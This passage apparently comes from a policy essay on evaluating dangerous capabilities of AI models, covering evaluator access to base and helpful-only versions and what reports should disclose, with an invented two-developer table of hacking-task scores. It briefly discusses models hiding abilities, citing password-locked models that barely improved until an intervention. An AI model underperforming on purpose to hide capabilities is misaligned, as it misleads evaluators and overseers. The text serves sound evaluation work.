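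Outsiders rarely have the model versions they would need for independent tests. Most comparisons of base and chat models use families such as Llama, Qwen and OLMo, whose developers publish both. For the leading closed models, outsiders can usually test only the chat model, with its refusals and the company's filters. They would need the base model to measure the whole alignment tax and a helpful-only version to measure how much of it comes from harmlessness training.

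Evaluators want a helpful-only model because it will help with harmful tasks such as cyberattacks, which is also a good reason not to publish it. A base model hasn't learned to refuse either, and someone with its weights could cheaply train it to follow instructions. Developers also withhold things to protect commercial secrets. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and a rival could learn a lot more from a base model's weights.

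These reasons are much weaker when the request comes from a trusted evaluator working under security rules. UK AISI asks developers for a helpful-only version, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning access. Its staff also want to talk to the people who know the model best, since they may already know which prompts work. The European Commission's chapter tells signatories to consider the security risks of giving evaluators deeper access, and to protect the tests accordingly. A developer can let evaluators fine-tune a model on the developer's computers without handing over the weights.

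### What a report would have to disclose

Two developers could publish the same score for different reasons. In the invented example below, both report that their model solved 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and both consider a score of 50% dangerous.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Helpful-only, fine-tuned on similar tasks | Chat model |
| Score at $10, $100 and $1,000 per task | 28, 30, 30 | 12, 21, 30 |
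| Runs in which the model refused | 1% | 15% |
| Runs that ended when the tokens ran out | 1% | 31% |
| Prompts and scaffolds tried | 40, with all results reported | 2 |
| Recovery of a planted ability by the same methods | 95% | Not tested |

Developer A's model seems unable to score much above 30%, since neither more money nor more prompts made much difference. Developer B's score was still rising when the budget ran out. Counting every refusal and every run that hit the token limit as a success gives a rough worst case of 32% for A and 76% for B. B's true figure is probably well below 76%, but the published 30% is not good evidence that it is below 50%.

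These details are useful only in combination. A flat curve can be misleading if the model is hiding an ability, since some password-locked models barely improved until an intervention passed a threshold, so it helps to know whether the same methods could recover an ability that researchers had planted. Trying many prompts is reassuring only if the developer picked the best one using separate questions. A reader also needs to know which attacker the developer had in mind and how much it added to the score to allow for methods its staff might have missed.

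A report on an alignment tax needs the same information for both the earlier and later models. A developer who spent a week on prompts for the chat model and an afternoon on the base model should publish both times, and preferably a helpful-only version's score.

Some of this information is sensitive, since a prompt that reliably gets a model to write malicious code would help attackers, and a detailed description of a fine-tuning method might help competitors. But a developer can publish the curve, the failure counts and the number of methods tried without the prompts, and let an outside evaluator check the rest. METR handled Anthropic's redactions similarly, by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.
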